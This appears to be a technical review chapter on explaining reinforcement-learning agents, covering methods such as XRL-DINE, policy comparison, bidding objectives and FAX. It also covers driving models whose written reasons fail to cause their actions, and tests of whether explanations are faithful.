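When an observation contradicts one of its rules, WorldCloner splits the rule and adds a new one. It then trains the policy on experience simulated with the updated rules. The changed rule could also help an operator, since it records what is different, for example that the blue key now opens the door.

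Balloch also compared eleven exploration methods. NoisyNets, which explores by adding learned noise to the network's weights, adapted well both when the key changed and when a simulated walker's thighs grew longer. The measure of speed counts only runs that adapted, so a method that often fails can look fast. NoisyNets also makes exploration harder to recognise, because the agent never makes a separate random choice that it could log. An engineer would have to rerun the network without the noise and see whether the action changes.

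### Selecting the moments to explain

A learning agent that manages a web service makes more decisions than anyone can review. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents XRL-DINE, which selects some of these decisions and explains them by reward component. XRL-DINE learns the component values with the shared update of Juozapaitis and colleagues. The idea of selecting moments comes from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In that paper's online survey, a varied selection helped people judge an agent's ability, but too many kinds of moment in one video could confuse them.

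XRL-DINE flags a decision when one component would have preferred a different action and that component's values for the available actions differ by more than a threshold. A template then describes the conflict, for example by saying that the agent should add a server for revenue, but that changing nothing is currently more important for user satisfaction. Feit and colleagues call these moments "important interactions". A later user study renamed them "uncertain actions", which is misleading because the measure detects one component's strong preference for another action, whereas an agent is closest to undecided when the total values of two actions are nearly equal. The measure also does not show whether the state is unfamiliar.

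The program also flags peaks and troughs, using a separate network that predicts the state that would follow each available action. A component is at a peak if all the predicted states are worse for it than the present one, and in a trough if all are better.

XRL-DINE shows which component dominates by subtracting the value of each component's worst action from the values of all its actions. For the warehouse robot with a fragile load, the ramp would score 3 for time and 1 for energy, and the corridor would score 3.5 for collisions, 2 for cargo damage and 0.5 for noise. The totals would be 4 and 6, which still differ by the original 2 points.

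Feit and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated web service. The agent can add or remove servers, or change the share of requests that receive extras such as recommendations. Its reward weights user satisfaction at 4, revenue at 2 and running costs at 1. When requests rose, the agent cut the extras and gave up revenue, while the revenue component repeatedly favoured adding a server. At one step the agent changed nothing, and user satisfaction had the tallest bar for that choice. But user satisfaction alone would not have made changing nothing better than adding a server, and the much smaller contribution from running costs made the difference. An operator looking for the reason should therefore compare the bars for the two actions, since the tallest bar may be about as tall for both.

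The threshold largely determines how many conflicts the operator sees. Over 62,000 steps, adjusting it changed the share of flagged decisions from almost none to all, so seeing few conflicts may only mean that someone set the threshold high.

The demonstration began at step 22,575, after learning had settled, so the policy was not relearning while the workload changed. The peaks and troughs would be least reliable during relearning, because the network behind them trains on stored experience, and much of that would predate the change.

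Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, gave the XRL-DINE dashboard to 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers. The engineers answered eight multiple-choice questions about 21 steps of the same web service, covering why the system was in a certain state, why the agent had made a decision and which goals it was pursuing. They got 76 per cent right, where guessing would have got 21 per cent. The two hardest questions, at 61 and 63 per cent, were both in the group on why the agent had made a decision and how certain it was. Participants took about a minute and a half per correct answer. (The paper gives two-thirds of a minute, but the rate it reports is two-thirds of a correct answer per minute.) Of the ratings for usefulness, 64 per cent were positive, compared with 53 per cent for ease of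 use.

The study had no control group, because Metzger and colleagues thought that people without the dashboard could only guess. But the dashboard also contains ordinary graphs of the system's state, rewards and actions. A group with only those graphs would have shown how much the explanations added. In the journal version, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) added a control group, dividing 73 engineers into groups with and without access to XRL-DINE.

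The 2023 study did not test explanations of an agent that was adapting to a change, though Metzger and colleagues discuss the problem. If weaker machines replaced the servers, adding a server would help less, and the agent would have to detect this and start exploring again. Agents that learn a policy directly, with built-in randomness, can adjust without detecting the change or restarting exploration, but XRL-DINE cannot explain them because it needs action values.

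### Comparing the policy before and after

Once an agent has adapted, an engineer can compare its new policy with a saved copy of the old one. The two may differ in thousands of states, most of them unimportant. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, looks for the state where switching policies has the largest effect on the whole run.

Let the agent follow policy π₀ until it first reaches state s. It then either continues with π₀ or switches to π₁ for good. The impact of s is the difference between the two expected returns, measured from the start of the run. Lee calculates it from the number of times the agent expects to visit every state before and after reaching s. For a single starting state, the result comes to

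I(s) = d(s) · [V₀(s) − V₁(s)]

where V₀(s) and V₁(s) are the expected returns from s under the two policies, and d(s) is the probability of reaching s, discounted for the time it takes. Suppose the robot's old and new policies differ by 15 points when it is wedged behind the charging station, which happens on one trip in 1,000. The impact there is only 0.015 points, far less than that of a 2-point difference at a junction it passes on every trip.

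Lee tested the method on a four-by-three grid with a goal and a square of lava, where moves sometimes slip sideways. One policy takes the safe route and the other takes the shortest path. Both start in the same direction, and the method picks a square that the agent reaches by slipping, where the safe policy turns back and the other carries on past the lava. The policies' values differ by 0.191 on that square and the agent reaches it about 15 per cent of the time, so the impact is about 0.03. Comparing action values for a single step picks a different square, right beside the lava. Lee writes that the plain difference V₀(s) − V₁(s) also picks the square beside the lava, but the printed values are highest on the square that the impact measure chose. The example therefore does not show that weighting by d(s) improves the choice.

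Lee compared fixed policies in an unchanged environment. To use the method after a change, an engineer has to decide which environment the values should describe. Switching the warehouse robot from the ramp to the corridor loses 2 points a trip on a dry floor and gains 3.8 on the wet floor. An operator needs both figures to see what the robot gave up and what it avoided. The engineer should also rank states by the absolute size of the impact, because Lee's method searches for the largest loss and would miss states where the new policy is better. The calculation requires a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, and after a spill those probabilities are what the engineer is least sure of.

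### Objectives that bid for control

If only the list of objectives changes, an agent may not have to relearn anything. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) give each objective its own policy, which proposes an action and a bid. The highest bidder controls the agent for a fixed number of steps, and then all the policies bid again. In their main example, a robot feeds cats that wander around a shelter. The system adds a copy of the trained policy when a cat asks for food and removes that copy when the request ends. An operator can see at any moment which objective's policy is in control and what the others bid.

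The Winner-Pays rule discourages exaggerated bids by subtracting ρ times the winning bid b from the winner's reward. A policy's control gain G is the expected extra reward for its own objective from winning the round. Winning is therefore worth G − ρb, so a policy that wins with a bid above G/ρ loses more than it gains. At a Nash equilibrium, no policy can do better by changing only its own bid. By Shabadi and Mallik's theorem, if no policy randomises its bid at such an equilibrium, the policy with the largest control gain wins, provided that its gain exceeds every other by more than ρ and the maximum bid is high enough.

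The proof does not account for ties. Suppose ρ is 0.5, bids are whole numbers, and two policies have gains of 4.8 and 4.2. If both bid 8, each expects half the value of winning, which comes to 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Raising the bid to 9 would leave the first with 0.3 and the second with a loss, and a lower bid would earn neither of them more. The tie is therefore stable, and a coin toss decides which policy gets control even though the gains differ by more than ρ. Requiring the gains to differ by more than 2ρ rules out such a tie.

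Even without ties, a bid does not measure urgency directly. If the gains are 6 and 4, the second policy will not bid above 8, so the first can win with 9, although bidding up to 12 would be worthwhile. Single bids are even harder to interpret under the All-Pay rule, where losers pay too. With at least three policies and two clear leaders, the only equilibrium has random bids. If G₁ and G₂ are the two largest gains, the policy with G₁ wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), which is two-thirds for gains of 6 and 4. Its bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and G₂/ρ, a range that depends on its rival's gain, not its own. An operator would learn more from which policy wins over many rounds than from the size of one bid.

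In the cat shelter, the All-Pay auction scored 72.5 (requests met minus requests missed), the Winner-Pays auction 49.4 and the best single policy 51.8. In the Atari game Assault, both auctions beat a single policy, but most bids were zero, so control was nearly random and the bids showed little about priorities. Shabadi and Mallik also trained the policies with eight cats and ran them with up to fourteen. The least-served cat's meals per run fell from 8.2 on average with eight cats to 4.1 with fourteen. Adding cats tested the agent under a real change in its objectives, but nobody tested whether people could understand its trade-offs from the bids.

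The auction can also choose badly, because the largest single gain beats any number of smaller ones. Suppose the ramp is better for the warehouse robot by 3 points on time and 1 on energy, while the corridor is better by 2.5 on collisions, 2 on cargo damage and 0.5 on noise. The time policy has the largest gain, so it wins and takes the ramp, although the corridor is better by one point overall. Designers also have to tune the fee and the length of each turn. Every policy overbids if there is no fee, but a high fee stops them from competing. When turns are too short, the agent keeps switching between objectives.

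In a version where the robot also has to recharge, Shabadi and Mallik raise the charging policy's bid according to the battery level, so the winning bid partly reflects a rule they wrote. The bids also depend on what each policy learned in training, so a spill that no sensor registers would not change them.

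## Explanations put into words by language models

Operators have to interpret a bar chart or a list of bids themselves, but a language model can put an explanation into a sentence. The model can be separate from the agent, in which case it must examine the agent to explain it, or it can be part of the agent and write out reasons before the agent acts. In both cases, the explanation can read well but describe the agent incorrectly.

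### From a question to a tool

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about a trained agent by using the language model GPT-4.1 in five roles. A coordinator reads the question and picks a tool: Shapley values for questions about which variable mattered most, reward decomposition for questions about what the agent is trying to achieve, or a simulation for "what if" questions. An explainer then describes the resulting chart in words. The other three roles write, check and repair any code the answer requires.

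The test agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and it must keep the lower two at set levels. On 90 example questions, the coordinator picked the right tool 97.5 per cent of the time when its instructions included examples, and 96.6 per cent when they didn't. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle.

Reward decomposition normally requires the agent to learn a separate value for each component. TalkToAgent avoids this by working from the source code of the reward function. For the tanks, the reward at each step is

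r = −[ 100e₁² + 100e₂² + ‖u − u₋₁‖² ]

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two lower tanks, and the last term penalises abrupt changes in the pump voltages u. The coder rewrites this function so that it returns three numbers instead of their sum. The program then runs the agent forward in a simulator and records each number over time. The components therefore describe the policy the agent follows, provided that the simulator and the new code are right. An operator can check the code by confirming that the parts add up to the original reward, although a part with the wrong label would pass. The researchers did not measure how often the coder splits a reward correctly.

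If the operator asks what would happen if the agent were more cautious, the coordinator turns the adjective into a number α and applies

new action = last new action + α (original action − last new action)

With α below 1, each action moves only part of the way towards the one the agent chose. If the agent raises a voltage from 2 to 6 and holds it there, α = 0.3 gives 3.2 at the first step and 4.04 at the second. "Aggressive" behaviour uses an α above 1. The simulator runs the altered actions for a chosen period, then returns control to the agent. The operator compares the resulting water levels and rewards with those of the original run.

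This treats caution as slow change, which may suit a pump. But a warehouse robot that steered more slowly could hit more people, and an operator who asked for caution would probably mean fewer collisions. For such requests, TalkToAgent can also write a simple rule-based policy from a description and simulate it.

The explainer's sentences had the weakest test, since the researchers judged them themselves and ran no user study. In one example, the operator asked whether doing the opposite would stop the first tank's level from briefly moving the wrong way. The researchers interpreted the simulation as showing that the opposite action helped the first tank at once but made the same problem worse in the second. GPT-4.1 answered that the opposite action amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks, which leaves out the benefit to the first tank. The researchers also corrected an error in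 their Shapley-value code after producing some of the explanations. The explainer could not have detected the error, because it describes whatever chart it receives. The agent worked in the simulator where it had trained, so the experiment did not test explanations under changed conditions.

### Testing each claim against the policy

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, add a check before the user sees anything. Their method, FAX, also starts with a language model calling explanation tools and writing a draft, but then treats the draft as a set of hypotheses about the agent.

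The language model first splits the draft into claims small enough to test. In the survival game Crafter, for example, one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritizing iron. The model then notes what supports each claim. A result from running the policy counts as reliable evidence, but a Shapley value or the language model's general knowledge does not. For each claim without reliable support, the model plans up to three tests whose outcome the claim predicts. For example, if iron matters, removing it from the state should change the action.

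A program makes the edit and runs the real policy on the edited state. The claim is corroborated if the policy acts as predicted, refuted if it does not, and inconclusive if the test is invalid or ambiguous. The language model then writes the final answer, keeping corroborated claims, removing or rewriting refuted ones, and omitting inconclusive ones or marking them as uncertain. The language model can also test claims by counterfactual search, as long as running the policy confirms that the change alters its action.

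FAX could have helped the operator who thought the warehouse robot was avoiding a slippery floor when it was avoiding a dark patch. The robot would have taken the ramp if the spill had been edited to look like clear water, and the corridor if a dry ramp had been darkened. Either result would have shown that the robot wasn't responding to slipperiness. However, a program can only make such edits if it can change parts of the state separately. This is possible with the 104 named features in the Crafter agents' state, but a camera image has no named features to change.

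The tests can also reject a true claim. Suppose the robot takes the corridor whenever its load is fragile or its battery is low, and today both are true. Removing either condition alone leaves the choice unchanged, so FAX could reject both reasons although each is sufficient. Only a test that removes both conditions together would show that they matter.

FAX runs the policy for a single decision and does not simulate what follows, so an outdated model of the world cannot invalidate its tests. However, the tests cannot reveal a spill that no sensor registers.

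### What a score of 0.46 means

Kim, Mun and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to evaluate FAX. It uses three agents trained on the game Crafter with different reward shaping. Diamond Seeker earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds and Item Hoarder for a larger inventory, while Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios consists of an agent, a state and a question, such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. General knowledge of the game should not be enough to answer, because the agents were trained to pursue different goals.

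The score measures a form of simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict the agent's behaviour. Here a language model reads the state, the question and the explanation, then writes five predictions. Each prediction gives an edit to the state and the action that the explanation implies the agent will then take. A program makes the edit and runs the policy, and the prediction is correct only if it names the exact action the policy outputs. The score is the share of correct predictions.

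| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX without claim tests | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of claim tests | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but they were the least faithful of all. Asking the model to reflect on its draft did not help. When the researchers scored three versions of the same drafts together, FAX got 0.40, while the unrevised drafts and those revised after reflection both got 0.18.

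The score of 0.46 reflects how well the statements support predictions of the agent's actions, not the share of statements that are true. "It retreats when its health is low" may be true without determining whether the agent steps left or right, so a prediction based on it can fail. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction if the agent would have taken that action anyway. The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. With a smaller language model, FAX's score fell to 0.28, although the best alternative scored only 0.17.

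Each explanation also faces different tests, because the predictions come from its own claims. This may favor FAX, because its answers can report the results of edits it has just tried, and the predictor can propose the same edits again. In a separate experiment on tabular data, the researchers gave such copied predictions a weight of 0.3, but they describe no similar discount for Crafter. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating true but narrow test results rather than from a better account of the policy. A useful control would give a language model the same number of extra queries without directing them at particular claims, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not run one.

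The tabular experiment shows why the choice of agent matters. On three well-known data sets, where a random explanation would score about 0.5, the language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The language model had never queried the classifiers, but it could guess how a typical classifier would treat, say, a diabetes patient's glucose level. The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without tools dropped to 0.60 in the results table, or 0.68 in the text.

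FAX used about 38,700 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 14,900 without the claim tests. No people took part in the evaluation, so it is unknown whether the explanations would help an operator predict an agent's behavior. The edits put the policies into new states, but the researchers did not change how the game responded to actions.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

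The second kind of explanation comes from vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write text and produce an action. In a driving model, the text might describe a cyclist ahead and a decision to slow down, and the action is a planned path for the next few seconds. The text comes before the path, but that order alone doesn't show that the text is the reason for the path.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, began with a human evaluation of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models. They compared a version trained on demonstrations with one trained further with reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasons differed and whether they matched the image. The researchers also measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's. Reinforcement learning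 often improved the path even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is poor evidence of better explanations.

They then trained a planner of their own to make its words and actions agree. It writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision about speed and steering, followed by 24 points that trace its path over six seconds. A critic called Pinocchio, a smaller vision-language model, estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

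- from the image to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

The planner's reward is

reward = −(average distance from the human driver's path) + Σ log P(link is consistent) + format term

The format term penalises badly structured output. Because of the logarithm, one bad link lowers the score sharply. Five links with a probability of 0.9 lower it by about 0.5 points in total, but if one of them falls to 0.01, the reduction rises to 5 points.

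The planners trained on scenes from the United States. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany. "Consistent" means that all the links passed.

| Training | Consistent (%) | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.7 | 6.12 |
| Then rewarded for an accurate path | 43.4 | 4.17 |
| Then rewarded for matching reference reasoning | 57.5 | 4.28 |
| Then rewarded for path accuracy and consistency | 61.4 | 4.32 |

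The critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but path error was 4 per cent higher. The same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the critic's training data and judged these results, so the planner was in effect trained to satisfy the model that evaluated it. Gemini's judgements were at least reasonable, matching the majority of four human annotators on 100 traces in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link.

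For a harder test, the researchers changed what the agent saw by having Gemini add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and fallen cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. Every model failed in most of them. The planner trained with the critic described the hazard and stated a suitable response in 18.2 per cent of scenes, and changed its path suitably in 31.8 per cent. Its words and path matched each other and suited the hazard in 7.6 per cent (five scenes), against 4.6 per cent (three scenes) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. The percentages also imply that in at least nine scenes the planner changed its path suitably without both describing the hazard and stating a suitable response.

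### Whether the words cause the action

Consistency between a model's words and actions does not prove that the words caused the actions. A camera image could lead a model to write "cyclist ahead, slow down" and, by a separate route through the network, to brake. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this, describing consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Even the necessity depends on assuming that each step follows correctly from the one before. Suppose a model mistakes a shadow for a cyclist, writes "cyclist", and brakes because of what it wrote. Its explanation is faithful but fails the check that the description follows from the image. The critic therefore partly rewards describing the world correctly. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a related problem in a language-model policy that names the type of intervention a situation calls for. Reinforcement learning raised agreement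 between the stated type and the correct one from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but even when the stated reason is correct, the policy may have acted on a different one.

A direct way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions is to change the words and keep everything else fixed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the text each model had written and measured how far its path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

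Two of the models show that an explanation can be consistent with an action without causing it. AutoVLA's path ended on the side stated in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet replacing its stated decision with one from another scene had only 0.5 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, and negating the decision had 0.7 per cent. Rewriting the decision more freely had 8 per cent, and deleting the text had 19 per cent. AutoVLA needs some text in that position, but its meaning makes little difference.

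Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the reverse. Edits to the meaning of its text had 14 to 19 per cent as much effect as the camera, the strongest response to meaning among the four models. However, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. That figure may exaggerate the mismatch because the comparison used only the path's endpoint, so a car that nudged left in a lane bending right would count as contradicting itself.

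They also edited the camera images to erase the objects that three of the models had cited. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre that the text described. Text can therefore respond to changes in the scene and still misdescribe the driving.

Comparisons between models support the same conclusion, though less directly. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing written reasoning lowered planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them greatly. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation across models between accuracy on causal questions about a scene and accuracy of the planned path. Neither result shows what effect the words have inside a particular model.

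The practical danger is clearest when a driving model writes that it must stop but barely changes its planned motion. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of a simulated car driven by the model Alpamayo-1.5. When they turned the vehicle from facing along the lane to standing across it, the share of written reasoning traces that demanded a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so this test does not isolate the effect of the words. But in 120 recorded driving clips, swapping the written reasoning changed the planned forward motion less than altering any other input they tested. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed it most, roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

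A linear decoder could tell almost perfectly from the network's visual activations whether an obstacle was there, so the model had not simply failed to detect it. Yet 58.1 per cent of planned paths in the simulated hazard scenes ran into the obstacle. An operator who reads in the explanation that the car must stop therefore cannot assume that the car will stop.

Cercola and colleagues reduced these failures without retraining the model by adding a term that pushed the path away from the obstacle as the model generated it. When the term used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5 per cent. They also ran a simulation in which the car could replan as it approached a stopped vehicle. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake, the original model hit the vehicle 13 times and the corrected model never did. The correction did not use the written reasoning.

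## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

When a driving model writes that it must stop and then plans to drive on, comparing the two shows that the explanation is wrong. Other unfaithful explanations match the agent's behaviour but give the wrong cause. To catch these, researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as important, randomise the agent's network, change the environment, compare the agent with a simpler model of it, or ask people to predict its next action. Any one of these tests can pass an unfaithful explanation or fail a faithful one.

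### Removing what the explanation calls important

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), the usual test is to remove the features or time steps that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. Removing the rest should make little difference. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes both kinds of test.

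*RICE* (2024) applies the idea to time steps. The explanation gives each step of a run an importance score, and the researchers find the window of l steps, out of L in the run, with the highest average. They let the agent play up to that window, force it to act at random inside it, and then hand back control. If d is the resulting change in reward and d_max is the largest change possible, the score is

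fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Suppose the window covers 10 steps out of 100 and randomising it causes a loss of half the maximum. The score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. A loss of one tenth, in proportion to the window's length, would score zero. But if randomising a single step causes a loss of one tenth, that step scores about 2.3, more than the ten-step window with five times the loss. Scores are therefore comparable only between windows of about the same length.

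The test also favours explanations that highlight steps where a random action is dangerous, which may not be the steps where the agent makes the choice an operator is asking about. Halfway up the ramp, random steering could send the warehouse robot into the rail and lose it 20 points. At the junction, the two routes differ by only 2 points, so choosing at random loses 1 point on average. An explanation that highlighted the junction would therefore score badly, even if the operator wanted to know why the robot took the ramp.

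In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the test in reverse for features. They hid a whole game frame, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. They tried five kinds of map on DQN agents in four Atari games, with 1,000 states per game. A DQN's action values reflect both how good the state is and how much better one action is than another, so they scored the two separately.

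The results depended heavily on how the test hid pixels. One method, Occlusion Sensitivity, makes its map by covering patches of the frame in black. In Pac-Man it scored 3.08 on state value when the test also used black, against 0.53 for a random map. When the test used random colours, it scored 0.54 and the random map 0.85. A version that covered patches in grey scored 2.98 when the test used random colours, but only about as well as a random map when the test used black. In two of the four games, when the test used random colours, a random map beat every method in the main comparison at finding the pixels behind the choice of action. A good score may therefore mean only that the explanation and the test hide pixels in similar ways.

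### The strange inputs that removal creates

Most Atari games have a nearly black background, so covering part of a frame in black effectively deletes the objects there. An agent would rarely see in ordinary play a frame with most of its objects missing, or one full of coloured noise, so the test puts the agent in an out-of-distribution state. The agent's output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the hidden part didn't matter.

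Blacking out part of an image to test whether an agent uses it can itself change the agent's behavior. The warehouse robot that avoids dark patches is an extreme case. If an engineer blacks out the ramp in the camera image to test whether the robot uses the ramp's surface, the robot takes the corridor because it sees a large dark patch. The result makes the surface look important, but the robot is reacting to the patch the engineer added.

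Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, try to correct this for classifiers. They start from a standard removal score:

Fid⁺ = average of [ 1(f(x) = y) − 1(f(x without its important features) = y) ]

Here f is the model, y is the correct label for input x, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A high score should mean that the features mattered, but it can also mean that the model fails on any input with parts missing.

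An earlier remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with the explanation's important features removed, so that the model learns to handle missing features. But the explanation determines which features are removed, so if it always removes the bird, the retrained model can recognise a bird from the shape of the removed area. ROAR also needs a new model for every explanation method tested.

F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fraction β of the whole. Since these parts are chosen without using an explanation, their locations reveal nothing about the answer. Zheng and colleagues then test the explanation by removing a random selection of the features it marks as important, never more than a fraction β of the input. Suppose an explanation marks 40 of an input's 100 features as important, and the test would otherwise remove half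 of those. With β at 0.1, it removes 10 instead of 20, so the number of missing features stays within the range used in fine-tuning.

They tested which score to trust by adding increasing amounts of noise to reasonable explanations, which gave them a known order from best to worst. They then correlated each removal score with that order for one explanation method, GradCAM, on the CIFAR-100 image set. A correlation of −1 means the right order, and +1 means the reverse. Plain removal got 0.81 and ROAR got 0.99, so both mostly ranked the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity got −0.60. On a second image set, F-Fidelity got −1.00, but plain removal did nearly as well, at −0.97. The companion test, which keeps only the important features, ranked the explanations correctly on both image sets whichever approach they used.

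Zheng and colleagues tested classifiers of images, sensor readings and text, not agents. An engineer could adapt the method by fine-tuning a copy of the robot's policy on camera images with random holes, using the original policy's actions as the labels. But the score would then apply to the copy, which could come to rely on cues that the original ignores, because training with holes makes a network less dependent on any single cue. Checking that the two policies agree on complete images would help, though they could still agree for different reasons. If all the images date from before the spill, the copy, like the original, will not have been trained on images of oil on the ramp.

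### Randomising the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing each new saliency map with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

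Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map regardless of the model's weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained model. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed with the weights, as they should. Maps from a third group of methods could look similar to the originals despite important changes. With integrated gradients, for example, the shape of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer bore no relation to those in the original map.

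Huber and colleagues ran the first check on their Atari agents and found a fault in Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for reinforcement learning. Its maps changed little when they randomized the output layer, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. The method measures how blurring a patch affects the outputs for all actions together. When they changed it to measure only the effect on the chosen action's output, its maps depended much more on the output layer.

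Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence that a map is faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that maps of pure noise get an excellent score, because any two of them are unrelated. A faithful map also shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, so an accurate map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Guided Backpropagation did badly in the randomisation check but beat several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the check's result depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks built to control for this.

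The check is therefore a poor way to rank explanations, but it can identify one that has nothing to do with the policy. It also works for explanations in words. An engineer could replace the warehouse robot's policy with an untrained one and ask again why the robot prefers the corridor. If the answer still mentions fragile cargo, it doesn't describe what the robot learned. The language model without tools that was compared with FAX would fail this check because it never queried the policy.

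### Changing the game instead of the picture

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which pixels affect the output, so researchers still have to interpret what those pixels mean to the agent. In a pool of 90 papers, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*) found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with any further experimental evidence.

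They then tested three such readings themselves. They edited the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen, rather than painting over pixels, so the agent always saw a picture that the game could produce.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Atrey and colleagues found that it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right, which means it depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. They didn't measure where the ball went, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in some places.

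In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, so the displayed score did affect its behaviour. But the highlight on the score followed nearly the same pattern in every version. Its differences from the original run were only weakly correlated with the differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so a viewer could hardly have told from the map that the agent was playing worse.

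The third case shows why recordings are not enough. Enemies seemed brighter when they were near the player. The 1,000 recorded frames supported this for one of the five enemies, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was only −0.028, and moving the other four had no significant effect either.

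Interventions mislead when they change more than the experimenter intends. Pouring oil on a ramp makes it darker as well as slipperier, so a warehouse robot that then takes the corridor instead could be responding to either change. Testing the robot with clear water, which makes the ramp slippery without the dark color, or with a dark rubber mat that isn't slippery would separate the two.

### Agreement in familiar conditions

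Researchers test a surrogate explanation by measuring how closely its actions match the agent's. They count the states where both choose the same action or, when actions are continuous, compute R², the share of the variation in the agent's actions that the surrogate reproduces. *DreamTest* (2026) uses surrogates to search for situations in which an agent fails. On episodes like those used to train them, the surrogates achieved an R² of 0.82 for an agent that parks a car, 0.79 for one that controls a humanoid and 0.64 for one that drives from camera images. These scores were high enough to rank situations by risk, which does not require the surrogate to get every action right.

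A surrogate's rules can predict most of an agent's actions without reflecting how the agent chooses them. *CDT* (2020), which imitates agents with decision trees, also examines whether repeated training produces similar trees. If two trees match the agent equally well but give different rules, at least one of them misdescribes how the agent decides.

Agreement also depends on which states the researchers compare. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a decision tree to copy a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, and measures agreement on a fixed set of recorded states. When each controlled the cart, the network made fine adjustments, while the tree switched rapidly between hard pushes left and right. The recorded states come from the original agent's runs, but a surrogate's small errors soon lead it to other states. TREX's surrogates,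 whose returns differed from the expert's by up to 36 per cent, had the same weakness before anyone changed the floor.

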